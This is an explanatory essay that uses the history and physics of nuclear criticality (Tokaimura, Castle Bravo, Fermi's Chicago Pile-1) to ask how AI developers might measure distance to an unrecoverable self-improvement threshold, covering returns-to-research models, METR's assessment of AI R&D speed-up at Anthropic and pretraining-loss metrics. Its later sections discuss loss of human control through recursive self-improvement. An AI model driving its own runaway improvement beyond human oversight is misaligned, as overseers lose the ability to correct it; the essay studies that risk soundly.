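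None of the accidents resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist, and none involved unknown physics. This is consistent with the margins in k having been large enough, but the record includes only accidents, so we cannot tell from it how often a margin kept an error from causing one. In these accidents, people breaking or misunderstanding the rules caused far more harm than errors in k.

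Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one criticality accident a year at their plants. The worldwide rate later fell to about one every ten years. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used vessels of unsafe shape for almost everything, but by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It attributes the decline to several changes, including the ANS-8 standards, better equipment design and closer oversight. Since these changes overlapped, the record does not show how much each contributed.

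### Tokaimura, 1999

The 1999 accident happened at JCO's small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Three workers were dissolving uranium oxide in nitric acid to make fuel for a research reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8%, and the rules limited each batch to 2.4 kg. The licensed procedure was to dissolve each batch in a special vessel and then move the solution to narrow storage columns, whose shape kept it subcritical.

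JCO had already departed from its licence by telling workers to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers then made a more dangerous change by using a precipitation tank instead of the storage columns. The tap under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles, while the tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer. But the tank was 45 cm wide, and the solution in it formed a squat cylinder that needed only about 10% more uranium to go critical than a sphere would.

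The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning with no sign of trouble. As they were finishing the seventh, the radiation alarms went off. The tank then held about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the batch limit. The same solution would have been far below criticality in the columns.

The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours because cooling water around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into it. It stopped only after teams working in short shifts had drained the water. Two of the three workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. Local authorities evacuated about 200 residents, most of whom received low doses.

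The licensed process had two safeguards, a limit on the size of each batch and a safe shape for storage. The workers bypassed both by collecting all the batches in the wide tank. The safeguards were independent as long as people followed the procedure, but the double contingency principle also has to hold for the ways people might depart from it.

JCO's licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible. The plant therefore had no criticality alarm system, and neutron detectors had to be brought from nearby nuclear facilities. In June 2026, the NRC proposed to exempt some American plants from the alarm requirement, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*. The exemption is part of *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a package the agency calls deregulatory. To qualify, a company would have to show that a criticality accident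 is physically impossible. JCO could not have met this condition, because its Tokaimura plant relied on procedure alone to prevent an accident.

### Calculations before a one-off test

Engineers at fuel plants can check their computer codes against many experiments, but the scientists who designed the first nuclear weapons sometimes had to rely on calculations about events that had never happened.

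One of their questions was whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. If nitrogen nuclei in very hot air reacted with each other and released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction might spread. Physicists at Los Alamos concluded that it would not, which cleared the way for the first nuclear test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

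The safety factor was the ratio of the energy that the hot air would radiate away to the energy that the reactions would release. It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6, so the air would always lose at least about 60% more energy than it gained.

The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the energy gains when they calculated the factor of 1.6. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided, and that all the energy released stayed in the heated air. The factor also came close to 1.6 only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that none of the bombs then under consideration could produce such temperatures. A bomb that could would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, they concluded, electrons in the hot air would lose additional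 energy to light, which would prevent a chain reaction. The true margin was therefore much larger than 1.6, but the report still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Scientists badly miscalculated the yield of a later test, the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo, which the United States detonated at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the expected yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The bomb produced 15 megatons, two to three times the prediction. Fallout spread over about 18,000 square kilometres and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

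About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a much larger yield.

A safety margin based on the known uncertainties would not have helped, because it allows for errors within a theory and cannot be relied on to cover a mechanism the theory leaves out. If the designers had predicted 6 megatons and added 50%, they would have prepared for 9. More precise measurements of lithium-6 would have made them more confident in the same wrong answer.

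The atmospheric calculation was less exposed to this problem. Nuclei cannot react more often than they collide, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could set an upper limit on the reaction rate without knowing which nitrogen reactions would occur or how often. A limit that follows from such a general fact can cover some mechanisms nobody has thought of. Their argument still depended on calculating the energy losses correctly.

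Benchmark experiments can also expose missing reactions. A code that leaves out an important reaction will give the wrong k for any experiment with materials in which that reaction matters. Castle Bravo used a new kind of fuel, so the test itself revealed the missing reaction. A similar calculation for AI would also lack benchmarks, since nobody has a system known to sit exactly at the unrecoverable threshold.

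## How is a critical point approached when nobody knows exactly where it is?

For a benchmark experiment, researchers have to bring real material to k = 1, often without knowing how much this will take. *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), the American Nuclear Society's standard for such work, notes that researchers often cannot fix the control settings in advance, because finding them is the purpose of the experiment. They therefore approach criticality in steps, counting neutrons after each one to estimate how far they still have to go.

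### Measuring the distance with neutrons

Experimenters place a steady neutron source among the fuel. Each source neutron can start a chain of fissions, but every chain dies out while k is below 1. Bernard's Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture *Subcritical Multiplication and Reactor Startup* gives the example of a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation to fuel with k = 0.6. The first 100 neutrons produce 60 more, those 60 produce 36, and so on, while the source keeps adding 100. The population climbs from 100 to 160, then to 196, and levels off at 250.

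In general, the final population is the source strength times 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, a sum that equals 1/(1 − k). This factor is the multiplication, M:

M = 1/(1 − k), so 1/M = 1 − k

M grows without limit near criticality, which makes it hard to extrapolate. As k rises, 1/M falls in a straight line and reaches zero at k = 1.

| k | M | 1/M | Generations needed to come within 1% of the final level |
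|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 459 |

Operators seldom know the exact strength of their source. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), they instead divide the count rate from before the first step by the current count rate. The result is proportional to 1/M, so both reach zero at the same point.

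### Going half the remaining distance

*Critical Experiment Training at Sandia* (Harms, 2011) gives data from a class at Sandia National Laboratories. The students began with 836 fuel rods, at a k of about 0.95, and then increased the load to 895. The inverse count rate fell from 1 to 0.664, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero at 1,011 rods, the projected critical load. Sandia's rule is to go halfway from the current load to the projected critical load, here 953 rods. The class went to 950 and repeated the calculation.

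| Rods loaded | Count rate | Inverse count rate (first = 1) | Projected critical load | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 6,130 | 1.000 | | |
| 895 | 9,237 | 0.664 | 1,011 | 953 |
| 950 | 15,377 | 0.399 | 1,033 | 991 |
| 989 | 24,647 | 0.249 | 1,054 | 1,021 |
| 1,022 | 48,744 | 0.126 | 1,056 | 1,039 |
| 1,039 | 98,406 | 0.062 | 1,056 | 1,047 |
| 1,047 | 165,607 | 0.037 | 1,059 | 1,053 |
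| 1,055 | 626,813 | 0.010 | 1,058 | 1,056 |

The true critical load was 1,059.6 rods, so every projection was slightly too low, which is the safe direction. The last step broke the halfway rule because eight rods, the smallest load the class could add, took them about two thirds of the way to the projected critical load.

Nobody was near the fuel when k was at its highest. Staff placed the rods in a drained tank and left the room before flooding the tank with water, which raises k. After taking the count, they drained the tank before anyone went back in.

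Going halfway to the projected critical point keeps the assembly subcritical as long as the projected distance is less than twice the true one. If the projections are accurate, each step halves 1 − k and doubles the count rate, so after ten steps about a thousandth of the original distance remains. *Approach to Critical* (2004), a training text for a Canadian power station, turns this into a rule of thumb for restarting a reactor after a long shutdown. Operators gradually remove gadolinium, a neutron absorber, and when power has risen a thousandfold, the reactor is usually close enough to critical for the normal control system to take over.

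Other teams take smaller steps near the end. The Raleigh Reactor's *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, written for a research reactor in North Carolina, predicted a critical mass of 715 g of uranium-235, give or take 50 g. Its operators were to start with 400 g, add another 100 g, and extrapolate after each addition. Within 5% of the critical mass, they were to add small amounts and wait after each one. They could then test for criticality by removing the neutron source. If the neutron count fell, the reactor was still subcritical, and if it stayed constant, the reactor was critical. Whoever added fuel had to be ready to withdraw the same amount immediately.

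### When the plot misleads

The Sandia curve was steep at first and then flattened, so early projections were too low. A curve that starts flat and then steepens makes them too high. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), operators withdraw a control rod, which absorbs neutrons. The first two inches raise the count rate only from 50 to 55 per second, and a line through those two points projects criticality at 22 inches. The reactor becomes critical at about 13. An operator who then withdrew the rod half the remaining projected distance would stop at 12 inches, about an inch short of criticality.

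A badly placed detector can make the halfway rule fail. Bernard recommends putting the source in the middle of the fuel and the detectors outside it. If the source and detector are both at the centre, or both outside, the detector registers mostly neutrons straight from the source. Suppose it picks up 9 of these per second, plus M neutrons per second from the fuel. The count is 11 at k = 0.5 and 14 at k = 0.8, and a line through the inverse counts reaches zero at k = 1.9. Going halfway from 0.8 to 1.9 would take the assembly to k = 1.35, far into the supercritical range.

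Experimenters use more than one detector partly to catch such errors. At Sandia, the two detectors agreed closely while the class was adding rods but disagreed in a demonstration with two lumps of fuel under water. When staff moved the lumps from six rows apart to five, one detector's data projected criticality at 3.9 rows and the other's at 2.1. Both were wrong. The count rate peaked at about three rows and then fell, because closing the gap also squeezed out the water that slowed the neutrons. If someone had found the lumps touching and pulled them two rows apart to make them safer, the count rate would have risen tenfold.

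Mistakes can also produce false alarms. McLaughlin (1991), in *American National Standard ANSI/ANS-8.6, Safety in Conducting Subcritical Neutron-Multiplication Measurements In Situ*, describes neutron measurements at a plutonium waste site at Hanford, in Washington State. Analysts at first thought the site might be close to critical, but later data showed that it was far below critical. McLaughlin argues that sound readings depend on experienced people, who were becoming scarce.

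### The same slowing as before a tipping point

If n is the number of neutrons in one generation and S is the number the source adds, then

n in the next generation = k · n + S

The population settles at S/(1 − k). Any gap from that level is multiplied by k each generation, so it halves at k = 0.5 but shrinks by only 1% at k = 0.99. Near criticality, the population takes about 4.6/(1 − k) generations to come within 1% of its final level.

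This is critical slowing down. The recovery rate from the earlier tipping equation corresponds to 1 − k per generation, and it reaches zero at the threshold. The multiplication M and the settling time are both inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so they grow together. Experimenters who plot 1/M are therefore plotting the recovery rate.

They can measure it far more easily than climate scientists. The neutron source provides a steady push, whereas climate scientists have to rely on the weather, and the control parameter can be held still for as long as the measurement takes. They also know what shape to extrapolate, because in neutron theory 1/M is a straight line in k for any material, whereas the right shape for the tipping equation depended on the type of threshold. The remaining uncertainty is how k depends on rods, water or spacing.

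Counting too soon makes criticality seem further away than it is, which is the dangerous direction for an error. If experimenters start with no neutrons at k = 0.99 and take a count after 100 generations, they see only 63% of the final level and put 1/M at 0.016 instead of 0.010. *Water Moderated Critical Experiments* (Harms, 2015) teaches students to keep counting until a reading comes out lower than the one before, and then to take a few more. A drop suggests that the count has stopped climbing steadily and is now varying by chance.

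Physicists can also estimate the recovery rate from random fluctuations in the neutron count, much as climate scientists do with ocean temperatures. This method has a similar weakness. *Estimating subcritical multiplication from stochastic neutron noise* (2026) shows that two systems can recover at the same rate while differing in both multiplication and neutron leakage. A second recovery rate can distinguish them, but only if the detectors on either side of the material respond almost equally. The closer the system is to criticality, the more closely their responses must match.

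### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team used this kind of stepwise approach in 1942 to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university stadium. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium. According to Argonne National Laboratory, Fermi had earlier worked out the equation for the critical size at a blackboard in front of Arthur Compton, who led the project.

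*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports the measurements. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so the team needed no separate source. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured the radioactivity, A, that the neutrons had induced in it. A larger pile has more neutrons at its centre even if its material is no better at sustaining a reaction, so they could not simply extrapolate 1/A. In theory, A grows with the square of the pile's effective radius, R, for a lattice that would be exactly critical only at infinite size. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A, which would stay constant for such a lattice and fall to zero at criticality for a better one.

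In this selection from his table, the last column extends a straight line through each value and the one above it:

| Layers | Intensity A | R²/A | Projected critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Readings taken close together were less reliable. A line through the values for layers 19 and 23 would have put criticality at layer 68.

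Well before the pile reached the critical layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, and removed them once a day to take a measurement. Any one strip could keep the pile subcritical. They stopped building at layer 57, one layer past the critical size. With all the cadmium out, k was then about 1.0006.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team withdrew the last cadmium strip from the pile in stages. Before one pull of twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing instead of levelling off. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. Fermi reports that with all the cadmium removed, it doubled about every minute. He also reports that an automatic safety device ended the first run by releasing rods that weights pulled into the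 pile.

### What happens above k = 1

The reaction grew this slowly only because some neutrons appear late. In a typical modern reactor, a prompt neutron, one released directly by fission, causes the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a reactor at k = 1.0006 would double its power roughly every tenth of a second. But about 0.65% of neutrons come from fission fragments that decay an average of 12 seconds later. Bernard calculates that these delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to 0.079 seconds, almost 800 times as long.

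He shows the limit of this protection with a population of 10,000 neutrons. At k = 1, each generation consists of 9,935 prompt neutrons and 65 delayed ones. If k rises by 0.00325, the next generation has 9,968 prompt neutrons, still fewer than 10,000, so the reaction cannot grow without waiting for the delayed ones. If k instead rises by 0.0098, there are 10,032 prompt neutrons, and the reaction can grow on these alone. With ten thousand prompt generations a second, it doubles about every 0.02 seconds, too fast for an operator to control.

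A reactor therefore has a second threshold, prompt criticality, at a k of about 1.0065. Engineers call the distance between criticality and prompt criticality one dollar, and Chicago Pile-1 used about a tenth of it. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that each safety device in a critical experiment must be able to bring the assembly at least one dollar below criticality.

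Delayed neutrons also lengthen the wait below criticality. For one of the pile's control strips, Fermi found that the settling time was 230 minutes divided by the strip's distance in centimetres from the critical position. This inverse relationship is the 1/(1 − k) law. At one centimetre the wait was about four hours, and at half a centimetre about eight.

Heat also changes k. In most reactors, k falls as temperature rises because hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting, and hot water is less dense and so slows fewer neutrons. A rise in power therefore limits itself. The Raleigh procedure's conclusion that exceeding the critical mass would not be hazardous relied on this effect.

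At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the feedback worked the other way. Graphite slowed the neutrons in that reactor, and the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so k rose, the power increased and more water boiled. On 26 April 1986, operators were running the reactor at low power for a test, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they tried to shut it down, the graphite tips of the rods entered first and pushed water aside, which raised k further. The power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor.

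A careful approach at very low power would not have revealed this danger. As Bernard explains, a reactor running at a few watts does not warm up noticeably, so these feedbacks don't appear. Experimenters can find the point where k = 1 without learning how k will change at full power.

Experimenters sometimes make mistakes even while looking for the critical point. Most of the accidents in the Los Alamos review happened in research reactors or critical experiments. The physicist Louis Slotin died in 1946 after a part slipped in an assembly he was adjusting by hand, and Los Alamos then moved to remote control. *Criticality Accidents* describes a 1961 case at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in which two pieces of uranium came together too quickly. The chain reaction hurt nobody and damaged nothing, and work resumed the next day.

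The American Nuclear Society accepts a higher chance of accidents in these experiments than would be tolerable in a power reactor because the assemblies contain little built-up radioactive material and the staff work behind shielding. The stepwise approach reduces the chance of crossing a threshold by accident, but experimenters can accept the remaining risk because they expect to survive a crossing. Developers approaching an unrecoverable AI threshold could not count on surviving one.

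### How much did Fermi's understanding matter?

Chicago Pile-1 had no containment building and stood in the middle of a city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it was still safe because Fermi understood it. He knew he was dealing with an exponential process, what would happen at k = 1, and why he must not go much further. They write that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help if nobody had known what was happening inside the pile. They conclude that AI developers are in that position, because nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction.

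Fermi knew from theory to plot R²/A. From the first two readings in his table, someone who plotted the inverse of the raw intensity would have projected criticality at layer 24, and might have stopped trusting the method when the pile did not go critical there. Fermi also knew from theory that zero on his plot meant criticality, and that delayed neutrons would give him time to react just beyond it.

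But theory did not predict the critical point accurately. The team had planned a larger pile because, according to the official history *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, earlier experiments had put the multiplication factors too low. Fermi estimated the error at about 0.003 or 0.004, around half the distance between criticality and prompt criticality. The error was in the dangerous direction, because a team that trusted the calculation and built the whole pile without measuring would have passed the critical size unexpectedly. The daily measurements prevented this, and the cadmium strips and automatic rods gave further protection. According to the Nuclear Museum, the scientists still could not be sure they could control the reaction.

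Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong. An unknown effect that raised k as the reaction grew might have made part of Chicago uninhabitable. Fermi ran the pile at very low power, which avoided many of the complications that appear in useful reactors.

Measurement therefore does need theory, but less than the argument implies. Fermi's team could correct a wrong estimate of the critical size as they built, because they knew which quantity would reach zero at that size, whatever the quality of their graphite and uranium. AI researchers might also manage with a limited theory, without a full account of how AI systems think, but they do not yet have even a limited one. They can plot test scores against computing power and extend the line, but nobody knows what score, if any, would correspond to the point where people lose control.

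## What could play the part of the multiplication factor for AI?

The closest counterpart to k comes from models in which AI systems do AI research. Better AI produces better AI, much as fissions cause further fissions, and a single number determines whether the process speeds up or slows down. Companies already measure other quantities far more precisely, such as how well a language model predicts text, but a multiplication factor also needs a critical value that theory predicts.

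### Returns to research

Tom Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, described such a number in 2025 while studying a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the number of computer chips stays the same. Software efficiency is how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. The number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Total effort includes all research done so far, because discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out.

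Suppose AI does all the research. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With total effort E, software efficiency S and suitable units,

S = E^r and dE/dt = S, so dE/dt = E^r

Dividing by E gives the growth rate of effort, E^(r − 1). This rises over time if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant at exactly 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones go like this:

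| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

The match with k is imperfect. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, while AI progress with r below 1 continues at a slowing pace. Above 1, fissions double at regular intervals, but each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about nine years at r = 1.2. Real software would reach some limit first, and r would fall as the software approached it.

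The match is closer when something outside the loop keeps pushing. In the neutron experiments this was the neutron source, and in AI it is the growing supply of chips. If the number of chips grows at a steady rate g and r is below 1, total effort eventually settles into growth at the rate

g/(1 − r)

The feedback therefore multiplies growth by 1/(1 − r), as fission multiplies source neutrons by 1/(1 − k). At r = 0.8, effort grows five times as fast as the supply of chips.

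AI does not yet do all the research, so suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of research by only a%, where a is between 0 and 1. The equation becomes dE/dt = E^(a·r), and the critical condition is a·r = 1. With r = 1.2, the percentage growth rate of E would start to rise over time once a passed 0.83. Developers could cross this threshold by handing more of their research to AI, even if r stayed the same.

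### How well do researchers know r?

Davidson and a colleague gave r a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* likewise notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. But the range for r includes values well below 1, at which progress slows down.

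To estimate r, researchers divide the number of doublings in software efficiency by the number of doublings in total effort over the same period. Both are hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. Suppose total effort doubled twice in a year. If efficiency tripled, r would be 0.8, and if it rose tenfold, r would be 1.7. Uncertainty about efficiency alone can therefore put r on either side of the threshold.

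It also matters where the gains came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 by training small models. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems that only improved model designs would be working on the smaller source of past gains. Patel and Han used far less computing power than AI companies do, and the split might differ for larger models.

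The main objection to a software explosion concerns experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more researchers sharing the same chips may just wait longer. A standard economic formula describes this:

R = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the rate of research, L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If L and C both start at 1 and only L increases, research can never go more than twice as fast when ρ is −1, even with a million times the labour, or more than 32 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is 0 there is no ceiling, but quadrupling the labour only doubles the speed, so a is one half and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

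Davidson and others reply that researchers can get more out of the same computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers can choose more informative experiments or learn from small ones. Estimates of ρ from other industries also cover much smaller changes than a million-fold increase in labour. The reply is weaker if important discoveries require experiments as large as the newest models. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, and a full-scale experiment would then need as much computing power as before.

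Even with a low ceiling, research could speed up a lot. With ρ at −0.2, it could go ten or twenty times as fast for a while before the shortage of chips slowed it down.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Nobody has published a direct measurement of r at an AI company. The closest published work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.

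According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

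Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, AECI, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

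METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against experiments imposing a very low ceiling, but a twofold speed-up is too small to distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling.

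Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but its public wording differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that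 they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A factor of 2 is a convenient benchmark, like the 2 °C goal in climate policy, and has no special status in the models of r.

The multiplication formula could be used to convert a speed-up into a distance from the threshold, which is a·r = 1. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Setting this equal to 1/(1 − a·r) gives a·r = 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.2 and 0.5 for the low and high ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. On this reading, Anthropic would be well below the threshold.

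That reading is probably too reassuring. The formula holds only after growth has settled, which takes longer the closer a·r is to 1. Fermi's team could leave the pile unchanged overnight before measuring it, but AI companies keep giving more work to newer models, so a rises during the measurement. As with neutrons, measuring too soon makes the threshold seem further away than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the same assessment and suggests that full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without needing people) may be less than a year away. Researchers cannot tell which reading is right from a single speed-up figure, but they might be able to from a series of them if they also knew how much of the work AI was doing each time.

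### What the nuclear comparison assumes

Yudkowsky's argument that smooth progress in AI could have abrupt results relies on a pile behaving very differently just below and just above k = 1. But the change is less sudden in a pile with a neutron source, which at k = 0.999 already produces a thousand neutrons for each one supplied. Anyone counting neutrons would see a large increase long before criticality. If AI research resembles a pile, it should also speed up noticeably while a·r is still below 1. The acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with r being too low for an explosion ever to happen.

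Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates two events that people tend to merge: a pile's change from almost inert to highly reactive at critical mass, and the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Yudkowsky compares AI to the pile, assuming that adding intelligence to a system does little until it reaches a critical level, after which improvements follow one another much faster than people could make them.

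The history of weapons does not support that assumption. Grace attributes the jump in explosive power to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength between them. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Critical mass could explain only a tiny part of the jump, because people had known for less than seven years that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if weapons had improved gradually over those years, they would still have made about a thousand years' worth of progress at the historical rate. The abrupt invention of nuclear weapons is therefore not evidence that AI will arrive abruptly.

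Another objection is that a pile has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improvement have only one. In a pile, the fuel and its arrangement determine k, and the number of neutrons grows. Adding neutrons to a subcritical pile does not make it critical. In the self-improvement models, intelligence both grows and produces the improvement. Fire may be a better comparison, because it needs enough heat to start and then releases the heat that keeps it going.

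The models of r partly answer this objection. In them, software efficiency grows as the number of neutrons does, while r and a together play the part of the fuel. But developers cannot set r, which depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. They can set a by deciding how much research to give to AI, but a also tends to rise as software improves, because more capable systems can take over more of the research. The Chernobyl reactor had a similar feedback, in which a rise in power increased k. In such a system, people may take the last deliberate step toward the threshold while they are still below it, with growth then carrying the system across.

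### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss is much easier to measure than r. In pretraining, developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. They then give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of the word "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so some writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

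In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this measure as a shared yardstick for AI companies. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. To start the comparison, he published OpenAI's own measurements, made on internal computer code that the company keeps out of training. The losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last two columns follow from them:

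| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Models became much more capable while their predictions improved only slightly. Their typical predicted probability rose by ten percentage points from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to a model that could solve open problems in mathematics.

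The recent decline was also unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A model starting from 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in about five or six months at the new rate and around three years at the old one.

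One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary one, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of research at once. In that case the rate should fall again after the company has caught up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the bend might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

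Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why loss departed from its trend when two indices of capability did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, such as by reasoning at length before answering. Someone tracking only loss would conclude that progress had suddenly become seven times as fast.

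### Equal loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards successful outputs and teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

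Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much it can miss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either, but it scores only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

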